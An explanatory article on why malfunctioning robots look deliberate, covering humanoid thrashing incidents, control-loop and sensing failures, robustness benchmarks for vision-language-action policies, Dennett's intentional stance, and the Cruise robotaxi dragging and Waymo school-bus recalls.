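Human abilities usually occur together. Almost anyone who can dance across a room can also see the furniture, recognise a child, and understand "stop". In a robot, each of these abilities may require separate hardware and software. The dance can be a stored file, while avoiding a table requires a sensor that covers the table, software that recognises it, and a connection that lets this software change the movement. A humanoid can therefore dance very well without having any of the other abilities.

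People can pick up a box, so they expect a humanoid to be able to pick one up too, and in much the same way, to use an example from *Acceptable Misalignment*. The robot's surroundings also influence expectations, according to *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025), which warns that a person cannot assume any common ground with a robot. A robot that greets guests in a restaurant looks like a member of staff, so guests may reasonably suppose that it knows as much about hot soup as the staff do.

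Some people go further and credit robots with understanding what others are thinking. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (Thellman and de Graaf, 2023) describes an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone distracting a Pepper robot and, while it looked the other way, moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. In this situation, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying, in effect, that it knew the person was trying to deceive it. To know this, a robot would need a model of the other person's mind, which Thellman and de Graaf argue robots lack. Those who made this mistake were also less willing to accept an unfair offer from the robot when dividing up resources afterwards.

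The largest recent study suggests that people both overestimate and underestimate robots. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, surveyed 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each watched 12 videos, some of real robots and some computer-generated. For the real robots, participants said whether a person was controlling the machine, where it could do the task, and which other tasks it could do. The answers below come from people who saw the videos without explanatory text.

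| Question about a real robot | Correct | Overestimated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Could it do this task only in a laboratory, or in the real world? | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Which easier and harder tasks could it do? | 27.9% | 35.0% |

Nakajima emphasises the overestimates. They were the most common error on the first question, where only about 10% of answers could have been underestimates. People readily assumed that a robot shown doing a task on film could do it in an ordinary room. On the second question, however, about 37% of answers were neither correct nor overestimates, so people must have underestimated the robot, or chosen an inconsistent set of tasks, about as often as they overestimated it.

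Participants often suspected a hidden operator when there was none. They correctly identified 64.7% of the videos in which a person controlled the robot, but only 44.6% of those in which nobody did. Overall, they were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Other participants saw text stating whether a video contained computer-generated images or a robot under human control. This improved their judgements of human control by only 2.9 percentage points and their judgements of the range of tasks by 1.2 points. When they watched videos without the text at the end of the survey, the second improvement was no longer detectable. Nakajima worked at the Robotics & AI Institute, which made the real videos, and so could check how each one was produced. The results may not apply to other companies' videos.

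The survey also cannot show how much of the overestimation came from human-like appearance or skill. The videos showed robots of various shapes, and every participant watched videos, so there is no comparison group whose expectations came from elsewhere. To test whether one human-like skill makes people assume another, researchers would have to show some viewers a robot with the skill and others the same robot without it, then ask both groups about an unrelated ability.

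### Expression has to be added

People unintentionally show what they are thinking and feeling. They glance at what worries them, slow down when they are tired, and tense up before lifting something heavy. Sciutti and colleagues mention this as a practical problem in experiments, because human actors find it very hard to suppress unintentional movements and glances. A robot makes no such movements unless its programming or mechanics produce them.

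People can therefore infer much less from the absence of a warning sign in a robot than in a person. A waiter whose arms are giving way under a stack of plates will probably grimace or look for somewhere to put them down. A robot whose motor is overheating can hold the same pose and facial expression until a protective circuit cuts the power. A robot also doesn't flinch when its leg swings towards a child. To flinch, it would need to detect the child, classify the situation as dangerous, and have a movement that expresses alarm. An engineer who had built the first two abilities would do better to make the robot stop than to add the third.

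Hesitation is especially easy to misread. When a person pauses before stepping forward, others often conclude that the person is unsure or letting them pass. A robot may pause because its computer is slow, its wireless connection has dropped, or its script includes a two-second pause, and then carry on regardless of who has stepped in front of it. A learned policy can also produce a smooth, confident-looking movement in a situation unlike anything in its training. Even if the software estimates its uncertainty, the robot's posture won't reflect that estimate unless someone programs it to.

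People can read a robot's effort correctly from its movement. According to Sciutti and colleagues, people who watched an iCub lift an object judged its weight as accurately as when they watched a human do it. The robot's movement carried information about the weight, and people could use it without learning new signals. But a designer could use the same control over movement to make an empty box look heavy, or to make a robot with a full battery slump as if it were tired.

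## What goes wrong inside a robot that suddenly moves dangerously?

A robot may thrash about because its motors are carrying out a calculation based on a false input or assumption. If a sensor reading is wrong, or the robot is in a position its software was not built for, the controller can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone gets to the off switch. The robot can look as if it is trying to get free because people thrash about when they are in pain, frightened or trying to escape.

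### Two robots on cranes

In July 2025 Cix Liv of REK, a San Francisco company that stages robot fights, posted a video of a humanoid hanging from a crane. The robot flails its arms and legs until the crane comes down. Liv joked that it had lost its mind, but he also gave a cause: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Futurism, 2025). A full-body policy is a learned policy that controls the arms, legs and torso together. Engineers usually train one in simulation, where a virtual robot practises moving and balancing on a floor. Liv later told the journalist Ashlee Vance that, without the ground, the robot could not stabilise itself in its normal way (Futurism, 2025).

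The only evidence for this is Liv's own account. Blaming his own team makes him more credible, but he had also asked people to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs, and Futurism could not tell whether the incident was a publicity stunt. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, noted that nobody had independently verified the clip. Ngo identified the robot as Unitree's H1, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, while Futurism took it for the company's smaller G1.

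People often confuse this video with one from May 2025, which also shows an H1 on a crane. Fox News, for example, placed Liv's robot in a Chinese factory. heise online's *Malfunction* describes the May clip, which does seem to come from such a factory. The robot was hanging from a frame, a common precaution against falls during tests, when it suddenly began to swing its arms. Two engineers dodged the blows, and one switched the robot off. Nobody was hurt.

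The cause of the May incident is unknown. heise online guessed that the code had an error. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated a YouTube channel's theory that a tether at the robot's head had disturbed its sense of balance and made it react as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed any explanation. Liv's account of his own robot would fit the factory clip quite well, but that isn't evidence that the same thing happened there. OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), a machine-written entry, describes the factory robot as attempting to free itself, but that is only how the movement looked.

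### A push that corrects nothing

When a humanoid standing on a floor tilts forward, its controller can make the ankle motors press the front of the feet down. The floor pushes back and turns the body upright. The measured tilt shrinks, so the next command is smaller. The controller is designed for conditions in which pushing reduces the tilt. If the robot is hanging in the air, its feet turn at the ankles, but nothing pushes back, so the tilt stays the same.

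A simplified example shows how much this matters. It is an illustration and does not describe the H1's actual software. Suppose a controller commands 200 newton-metres (N·m) of torque, or twisting force, for each radian of tilt, plus another 400 N·m per radian for each second the tilt persists. If θ is the tilt and *t* the time in seconds, the torque is

τ(*t*) = 200 θ(*t*) + 400 ∫₀ᵗ θ(*s*) d*s*.

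The first term responds to the current tilt. The second adds up past tilt, and engineers include it because a steady load, such as a heavy backpack, could otherwise keep the robot leaning slightly.

Suppose the robot hangs from a crane with its body stuck at a tilt of 0.1 radian, about six degrees. The controller commands 20 N·m at once. The second term adds 40 N·m after one second and 80 after two, bringing the total to 100 N·m even though the tilt hasn't changed. If nothing stopped it, the command would reach 360 N·m, the joint torque New Atlas gives for the H1, after eight and a half seconds.

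On the ground, the same robot also starts with a torque of 20 N·m. If that torque brings the body upright at a steady rate within half a second, the first term falls to zero while the second, accumulated term grows to only 10 N·m. The total never rises above 20 N·m. The remaining 10 N·m tips the robot slightly the other way, which makes the accumulated term shrink again. In the air, the same formula keeps increasing the torque.

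Engineers call this growth integral windup. They can prevent it by capping the accumulated term, or by switching off the balance controller when foot sensors detect no contact.

Windup alone would make a hanging robot push harder and harder in one direction, but thrashing can develop because a hanging body also swings. When the legs kick one way, the torso turns the other way, and the sensors register a new tilt. The controller then reverses its push, and if it reverses too late or too strongly, the next swing is bigger. Dynamic Business interpreted Liv's explanation as describing a balance system caught in this kind of feedback loop. A learned policy may have no separate term for accumulated tilt, though, and could thrash because its training never included such a combination of readings. Liv's explanation fits either mechanism. In both cases, the robot could have no fault, and the mistake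 would be starting the policy while the robot was in mid-air.

### False readings and false labels

A broken sensor can cause the same kind of trouble on solid ground. Suppose an elbow sensor is stuck at 30 degrees when the plan calls for 60. The controller calculates a gap of 30 degrees and the motor turns the joint, but the measured gap doesn't shrink, so the arm keeps moving until it reaches the end of its range or hits something. A missing reading can be just as bad if the software replaces it with a zero or the last value it received.

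*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how bad readings affect seven vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. Adding errors to the reported position of the arm's gripper cut the policies' success rates to 39% of normal on average. In the most severe test of missing body readings, three of the seven kept 7% or less of their normal success rate, while the other four did about as well as in the milder versions. Evidently some policies depend on those readings much more than others.

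Developers sometimes blame sensing for public failures. In November 2025, a Russian humanoid robot called AIdol staggered onto a stage in Moscow, waved, and fell down. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) reports that the robot's makers blamed calibration (the matching of sensor values to real positions) and the lighting. Outsiders cannot check this explanation.

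Software can also misinterpret data from a sensor that is working perfectly. Recognition software typically gives each possible label a score, and the planner acts on the label with the highest. A delivery robot might be programmed to stop for pedestrians but to pass close to posts. If it scores a person in a long coat at 0.52 for "pedestrian" and 0.48 for "post", it stops. If a shadow changes those scores to 0.49 and 0.51, the robot drives past within a few centimetres of the person, even though its planner, controller and motors have all worked correctly. *RobustVLA* (2025), a paper on making policies less sensitive to such disturbances, found similar errors in ordinary policies, which often misjudged where objects began and ended under blur, dead pixels or changed lighting.

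At a lantern festival in Taishan, China, in February 2025, an H1 seemed to lunge at an older person standing behind a barricade. Popular Science considers it far more likely that the robot failed to recognise part of the barrier, tripped over it and flailed while regaining its balance than that it singled the person out as a threat, as some viewers thought. This explanation is also inferred from the video, but it assumes only that the robot missed one object, while the viewers' theory requires it to have recognised a person, judged them dangerous and decided to attack.

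### Changing from one controller to another

A humanoid may use one controller to stand, another to walk and a third to get up from the floor. Each is designed to start from a certain posture. If the new controller's target is for the knee to be bent half a radian further than it is, and the controller applies 200 N·m of torque per radian of error, its first command is 100 N·m. A moment earlier the torque may have been almost zero, so the leg jerks. Programmers can avoid this by moving the target gradually from the knee's current angle. If the target moves steadily to the new angle over a second, it has moved only 0.01 radian after a fiftieth of a second, and the command is at most 2 N·m.

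An operator can also switch to a controller that is wrong for the robot's situation, such as a balancing policy when the robot is still hanging from its crane. The operator sees only a menu of modes and may have no warning that one of them requires the robot to be on the floor.

Many robots fell at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), Li Delong, a motion control engineer at Unitree, attributed the failures on the obstacle course largely to balance control, body coordination and the sequencing of movements. For instance, a robot that starts to climb before finishing its previous step begins the climb from the wrong posture. Some robots collapsed the instant the starting pistol fired, when a sprinter has to go from standing to running, but none of the engineers quoted gave that change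 as the cause.

### Too fast to correct

The faster a robot moves, the less time and space it has to correct a movement. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres for large robots in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 metres a second. At that speed, a robot whose controller updates 50 times a second would travel 23 centimetres between commands. The distance needed to stop is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the braking deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A robot running at 11.6 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop.

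Yicai Global reported that several robots could not brake after their race and hit the safety wall at the end of the track. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, said that a robot's motion is extremely hard to control at very high speed, and that a robot can lose its balance on a bend if its control software is not good enough. He was speaking about fast robots in general, not about any particular crash.

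The most widely shared crash happened in training, two days before the Games opened. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies the robot as an H1 and describes it veering off course, hitting equipment and buckling at the waist. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash At 'Robot Olympics' Training* (2026) instead describes it failing to slow down and running into a padded wall. A steering error and a braking error would have different causes inside the robot, and neither article gives an official cause.

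### Late commands and lost links

A teleoperated robot carries out a command slightly after the operator gives it, and its surroundings can change in between. If the link adds a delay of 0.4 seconds and someone is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, they are 60 centimetres closer when the command takes effect. An arm movement that was safe when the operator began it may no longer be safe.

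A delay may explain why a Unitree G1 kicked its operator in the groin in December 2025. The robot was copying the movements of the operator, who was wearing motion-capture equipment. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects machine-written summaries of the press coverage. One summary attributes the kick to a technical delay that mistimed the movement, but another attributes it to an error in measuring distance. If there was a delay, the robot may have repeated one of the operator's kicks after he had moved within reach.

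Chen and colleagues compared late commands with commands that never arrived. On average, their seven policies kept 70% of their normal success when some commands were dropped, but only 48% when commands were delayed. Delay did more harm to every policy. This makes sense, because after a dropped command the next one can use a fresh camera image, whereas a constant delay makes every command out of date. But the result depends on how many commands the researchers dropped and how long the delays were.

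When a link fails completely, the robot does whatever its designers chose for that case. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stay put. A humanoid on two legs needs constant small corrections to stay upright, so it falls if its motors are cut, and if its balance controller stays on, it keeps moving with nobody controlling it.

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, also in August 2026, a humanoid fell on its back and thrashed on the floor while staff struggled to shut it down. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) says the robot's remote link had reportedly failed. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), which relays a report from the Chinese portal Cnwest, gives no cause. A failed link would explain why staff could not stop the robot remotely, but not why it thrashed. One guess is that its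 balance controller was still running while it lay on its back, which would cause much the same problem as in a robot on a crane.

A working remote-control link can also transmit a movement the operator didn't mean to send. At an event in Miami in December 2025, Tesla's humanoid Optimus knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands above its head and fell backwards. Popular Science reports that many people thought the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla has used remote operators at past events, but it did not respond to the magazine's questions about this one.

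### How a small change becomes a large one

Learned policies can also fail because their training covers some situations much less than others. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a technical post by the maker of a warehouse humanoid, explains that collections of recorded human motion contain many examples of hands in common positions and few of hands at the limits of their reach. The policy still produces a command for a rare position, but its training has done little to determine what that command should be.

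If *o* stands for the sensor readings and *a* for the resulting action, a small change in the readings changes the action by roughly

Δ*a* ≈ *J* Δ*o*,

where *J* is the slope of the network's output at that point. Training tends to keep the slope reasonable near the examples, because steep responses there would produce bad movements and be corrected. Further away, nothing prevents a slope of 50, for example, at which an error of 0.01 radian in one joint reading shifts a commanded angle by half a radian.

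A steep response is sometimes the right one. If a post stands directly in front of a robot, the robot has to go left or right, because the average of the two would take it into the post. A good policy therefore switches abruptly between them, and moving the post by a centimetre can change which way the robot turns. Someone standing beside the post would see a sudden swerve with no visible reason.

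Errors can also build up over time. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a slightly unfamiliar place, where the next movement is likely to be worse. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors compound because a robot policy's outputs are physical actions. A one-millimetre error that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to less than a hundredth of a millimetre. So two policies that look equally good at the first step can end with very different errors.

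### Moving the camera

Researchers measure this by changing one thing about a familiar task and counting how often the policy still completes it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies this way on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Wang and colleagues later used the same changes to test six newer policies. The table gives the average success rate across the policies in each test.

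| Condition | Ten policies (Fei and colleagues, 2025) | Six newer policies (Wang and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Camera moved | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| Arm started in a different pose | 30.5% | 60.4% |
| Lighting changed | 61.0% | 95.4% |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9% | 80.0% |

The newer policies are much better. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, the success rate of one well-known policy, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. Its successor, π0.5, still succeeded 70.6% of the time in the later test. Changed lighting is hardly a problem any more in these simulations. But even the newer policies fail about four times in ten when the camera moves or the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, and they differ widely. One of the six, GR00T-N1.7, succeeded 97.9% of the time under normal conditions and 38.4% from a different starting pose.

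Moving the camera does more harm than dimming the lamp because each position in the image then corresponds to a different place in the room. A cup on the left of the picture may now be straight ahead of the arm, and a policy that has learned to reach left for it will miss. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, since it moves with the hand. After the main camera moved, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera, compared with 16.8% for a version without one.

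Fei and colleagues also found signs that policies had memorised where things usually are. Several did nearly as well when extra objects appeared on the table, but much worse when the object they had to pick up was somewhere new. The written instruction sometimes made little difference, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce where the policy had learned to pick up alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero. The arm tended to carry out the original task, so a person who heard the request would see it reach smoothly and purposefully for the wrong tin.

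Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of 22 disturbances and found overall success rates of 40 to 63%. They applied each disturbance at three strengths, and the results show how suddenly a policy can fail. As motion blur increased, π0.5 fell from 67% of its normal success to 36% and then 0.5%, while another policy stayed near 68% at all three strengths. Adding distracting text to the instruction left two policies with less than 2% of their normal success, even at the mildest strength. The other five kept 60 to 73%. Testing a policy at a few moderate strengths may therefore give little warning of where it breaks down.

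Physical robots show the same weakness, though the evidence is thinner. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a policy with several camera positions, then tested it from positions it had not seen. The policy succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task that involved lining up a gripper with headphones on a stand. Training designed to make its actions agree across viewpoints raised this to 14 of 30. With the same training, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment.

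None of these tests measures danger directly. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores leave out how hard a robot hits things and how close people are, and all of the simulated tasks use an arm at a table, which can't lose its balance and fall. An arm that closes its gripper a centimetre short of a cup and one that sweeps the cup off the table each count as one failure.

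## How does a robot's failure differ from a person's misbehaviour?

When a robot arm reaches for alphabet soup after someone has asked for tomato sauce, it seems to have ignored the request. A shop assistant who did the same might be distracted or rude, and either would reflect the assistant's state of mind. Whether a robot has a comparable state depends on what its software contains and on what people mean when they say a machine wants or knows something.

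### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. An observer could use any of them to predict what a delivery robot will do as it rolls towards a woman who has stopped on the pavement. From the physical stance, the observer works from the robot's mass, the current in its motors and the grip of its tyres. This calculation could predict to the centimetre where the robot will stop, but nobody on a pavement has the measurements or the time to do it. From the design stance, the observer relies on what the makers built the robot to do. Someone who knows that it brakes for obstacles can predict that it will stop, without knowing anything about its motors. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the robot as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to act rationally on them.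 The observer reasons that the robot wants to deliver its parcel and believes someone is in the way, so it will wait or go round her.

The design stance saves effort because we assume that the robot works as designed. The intentional stance saves more because we also assume that the design makes the robot act sensibly. Both assumptions usually hold for a well-tested machine, which is the main argument for the intentional stance. A pedestrian can't inspect a driverless car's code, but can usually predict its behaviour quickly enough by assuming that it has seen them and doesn't want to hit them.

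Dennett did not think a machine needed a real mind for people to interpret its behaviour in terms of mental states. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) quotes him as saying only that "one can explain and predict their behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to them". Thellman and Ziemke make a similar point about robots, saying they know of no evidence that people predict a robot better or worse depending on whether they think its mental states are real.

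### Is there a goal in the software?

Machine intent is the goal or next action encoded in a robot's software, and in some robots an engineer can simply read it. A route planner might store the location of a customer's door and give every possible path a cost, such as

cost = travel time + *w* × probability of a collision,

where *w* is a number that the programmers choose. The planner takes the path with the lowest cost. If *w* is 1,000 seconds, the robot accepts a five-second detour only when this lowers the probability of a collision by more than half a percentage point. An onlooker who called such a robot impatient would have a point, though the impatience would come from the programmers' choice of *w*.

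A learned policy is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, with no line of code that states its goal. Its engineers trained it towards a goal, for example by rewarding a virtual robot for staying upright. But the finished network can go on producing commands that no longer keep the robot upright, as apparently happened with the H1 on its crane. An engineer can read the next command but, like an onlooker, has to infer any larger goal from the robot's behaviour.

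### What does it mean to say that a robot knows something?

Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, doubts that the intentional stance is a good account of how people understand each other, let alone robots. Taking the stance means working out what a rational agent would believe and want, but nobody has clearly defined that kind of rationality, and people also make sense of behaviour that isn't rational. If Jones does something he knows is bad for him, his friends conclude that he wanted to do it anyway. Páez argues that we can't assume robots are rational even if engineers design them to be, because present-day systems rely on trained networks, which can depart from any reasonable standard of rationality and inherit the biases of their trainers.

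Páez also thinks there is too little evidence to conclude that people spontaneously attribute minds to robots. In many experiments, researchers ask participants what a robot wanted or believed, which can suggest the answer. Brain scans might avoid this problem, but the results he reviews conflict. In one study, brain regions associated with reading intentions were more active when a machine was more human-like. In another, these regions did not respond to artificial agents, however human they looked. Eye-tracking experiments like Thellman and Ziemke's also avoid leading questions, but a glance at one of a robot's arms only shows that the viewer made a prediction.

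Datteri questions whether people can attribute a belief to a robot without taking a view on whether the belief is real. He argues that attributing a belief already involves believing something about the robot, and that this belief can vary from person to person. The viewer who wrote that the robot in Xinjiang "knew exactly what it was doing" may have meant it literally, which Datteri calls realism. A reductionist would use the same words to mean something non-mental, such as a kick stored in a file. A fictionalist would be joining in a story about an angry robot. Someone could also choose to talk about the robot's knowledge only because doing so helps predict its behaviour, without holding any of these beliefs.

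Datteri's argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiment. But these attitudes could affect how people act in an emergency. Someone who thinks the robot literally knows what it is doing may shout at it, while a reductionist is more likely to look for the off switch.

### Why the intentional stance fails in a malfunction

Some robot failures make sense in terms of beliefs and desires once an investigator knows which belief was false. If a robot's software has no record of a table, it is reasonable for the robot to swing its arm through the table's position. A bystander can't see that the record is missing, so they predict that the arm will stop.

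Other failures can't be explained by beliefs or desires, such as when a short circuit drives a motor at full power whatever the controller commands. A technician then has to go back to the design stance and ask which part is not working as designed, and perhaps to the physical stance to find out why.

The intentional stance can also mislead people after the event, because it involves looking for a purpose that would make an action reasonable. If a robot's arm hits a table and an observer assumes the robot could see the table, the obvious explanation is that the robot meant to hit it. Páez notes that the feeling of understanding a machine can quickly disappear when it does something unexpected. Comments under viral videos suggest that some people instead still feel they understand the machine and conclude that it is hostile.

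### The crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about six metres. The taxi was empty and belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Much of what is known comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports into a single timeline and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

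The woman had stepped onto a crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her in front of the taxi. The driver later fled. The table gives times in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event | The taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | Predicts that she will cross the taxi's lane, and keeps accelerating |
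| −4.8 | She approaches the Nissan's path | Predicts paths on which the two could collide, but does not consider that collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Predicts that neither will enter the taxi's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Tracks her only intermittently and does not brake |
| −0.25 | The taxi reaches 31 km/h | Commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
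| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | Starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | The taxi is dragging her | Detects that the wheels are turning unequally, and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | |

According to Exponent, the taxi dragged the woman mainly because its software recorded a side impact. The software located a collision by checking where it had last tracked the object. The woman was so close to the front of the taxi that the laser sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the taxi. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the taxi was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

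A camera on the taxi's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. But the mislabelled map was a fault in the broad engineering sense, and the false record of a side impact was an error. Koopman stresses that software can work as its designers specified and still be inadequate for what happens on the road.

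### What a driver would have known

A human driver might also have hit the woman. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and at least another 1.1 seconds to brake from the taxi's speed. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, but the taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

But a cautious driver would probably have been going more slowly. The taxi more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's traffic code, which requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary action to protect a pedestrian on a crossing.

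Exponent's detailed figures are also less favourable to the taxi than its summary. In the summary, Exponent wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. But by Exponent's own calculation, the taxi would have missed her completely if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her.

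The difference between the taxi and a human driver is much clearer after the impact. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would have remembered that the woman had been in front of the car a moment earlier, even if they could not see her under it. The taxi's software had tracked her for about 36 seconds before it began to lose her, but it did not connect her with the object it then hit.

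### Motives and mistakes

The Nissan's driver presumably fled to avoid the consequences, a motive anyone can understand. The taxi's second movement can be fully explained without any wish to hurt anybody or escape. In this respect the taxi was more like a driver acting on a false belief than a hit-and-run driver.

People also do harm without a motive. Drivers have seizures, press the accelerator instead of the brake in a panic, or stop paying attention for a moment. Nobody would call a seizure misbehaviour, and many robot failures are closer to a seizure than to an assault. The Cruise taxi fits that comparison only loosely, because it pulled over in an orderly way, which a driver having a seizure doesn't do.

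Onlookers overestimate the role of character in human behaviour too. *A Robot's Sense-making of Fallacies and Rhetorical Tropes* (Hoorn and Tuinhof, 2019) gives the example of someone who arrives late for a meeting. Colleagues tend to conclude that the person is indifferent and overlook the possibility of a traffic jam. A robot's circumstances are even harder to guess because they include the contents of its map.

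People's motives can also shape a robot's design. Stranded Cruise taxis had blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged engineers to make the cars clear the road quickly. This is speculation, because neither commissioned report examined the company's safety practices.

### Warning signs

The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved off. According to Exponent, most drivers need up to a second and a half to respond even to an obvious hazard straight ahead, so nobody on the street could have reacted during the pause. A person who has just hit someone and is thinking of driving away will often hesitate or look round, which gives others a moment to intervene.

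This contrast is easy to exaggerate. A seizure can come without any sign a passenger would notice, and the experiments with bottles and cups found that people are poor at reading even ordinary intentions from movement. Machines sometimes give warning. On the morning of the crash, the same taxi had requested recalibration of its right front camera. Technicians cleaned the sensors and confirmed the problem was gone, and Exponent did not link it to the crash that night. Cruise's cars also rated their own malfunctions on a five-level scale and were supposed to stop and switch on their hazard lights at the three most serious levels.

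Such a system can only warn of problems the software detects. The taxi gave no warning before it started dragging the woman, because its sensors and computers were working and, according to its records, it was responding correctly to a side impact.

### Pleas, threats and awareness

A driver who hears a scream can stop, and the thought of prison may deter someone tempted to drive on. A robot will stop at a shout only if its makers built it to. Threatening it with punishment is useless unless its software can represent the threat and take it into account.

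Cruise's taxi sent live sound and video to remote staff in Arizona, but it was already pulling over by the time they were connected. The dragging ended because the woman's body resisted the taxi's motion, making one wheel spin. The software detected that the wheels had turned by different amounts and began to stop the car. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

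Panicking people may not respond to pleas either, and a robot that reliably stops on a voice command could be easier to halt than an angry person. Threats can also work on the company that runs the robots. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped its driverless operations in the state.

The taxi's software saved a 45-second video of the event from nine cameras and automatically gave the file high priority, but nothing in the software registered that the taxi had injured someone. People can also do harm without noticing, as when a lorry driver turns across a cyclist in a blind spot. But unlike the taxi's software, a person who later sees a recording will understand what happened.

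That understanding had to come from Cruise's staff. According to a colleague's interview notes, which Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one remote worker could "see and hear the bumps". By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not mention it to reporters, and in its first meetings with state and federal regulators it relied on a video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead and blamed poor leadership, including a fixation on showing that the Nissan had caused the accident. Wanting to protect the company's reputation is a human motive, and it arose after the crash, when people were making the decisions.

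### One fault in thousands of cars

Bad driving habits vary from person to person, while robots of the same type often run the same software. Suppose each of 3,000 drivers independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous habit near school buses. The number who have it will average 30 and almost always fall between 15 and 45. If 3,000 cars run one program that has a 1% chance of containing an equivalent defect, the average is again 30, but the number is either zero or 3,000. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after a crash involving one of them because a defect in shared software affects every car that runs it.

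Waymo's school-bus recall is an example of this. Waymo is the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove round the front of it, near children who were getting off, and along its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month.

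By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, about one and a half a week. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

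NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, describes a common pattern in the incidents. Cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then set off again before it had turned off its lights or folded away its arm. All 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had received new software by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The same number of human drivers could not be retrained that quickly.

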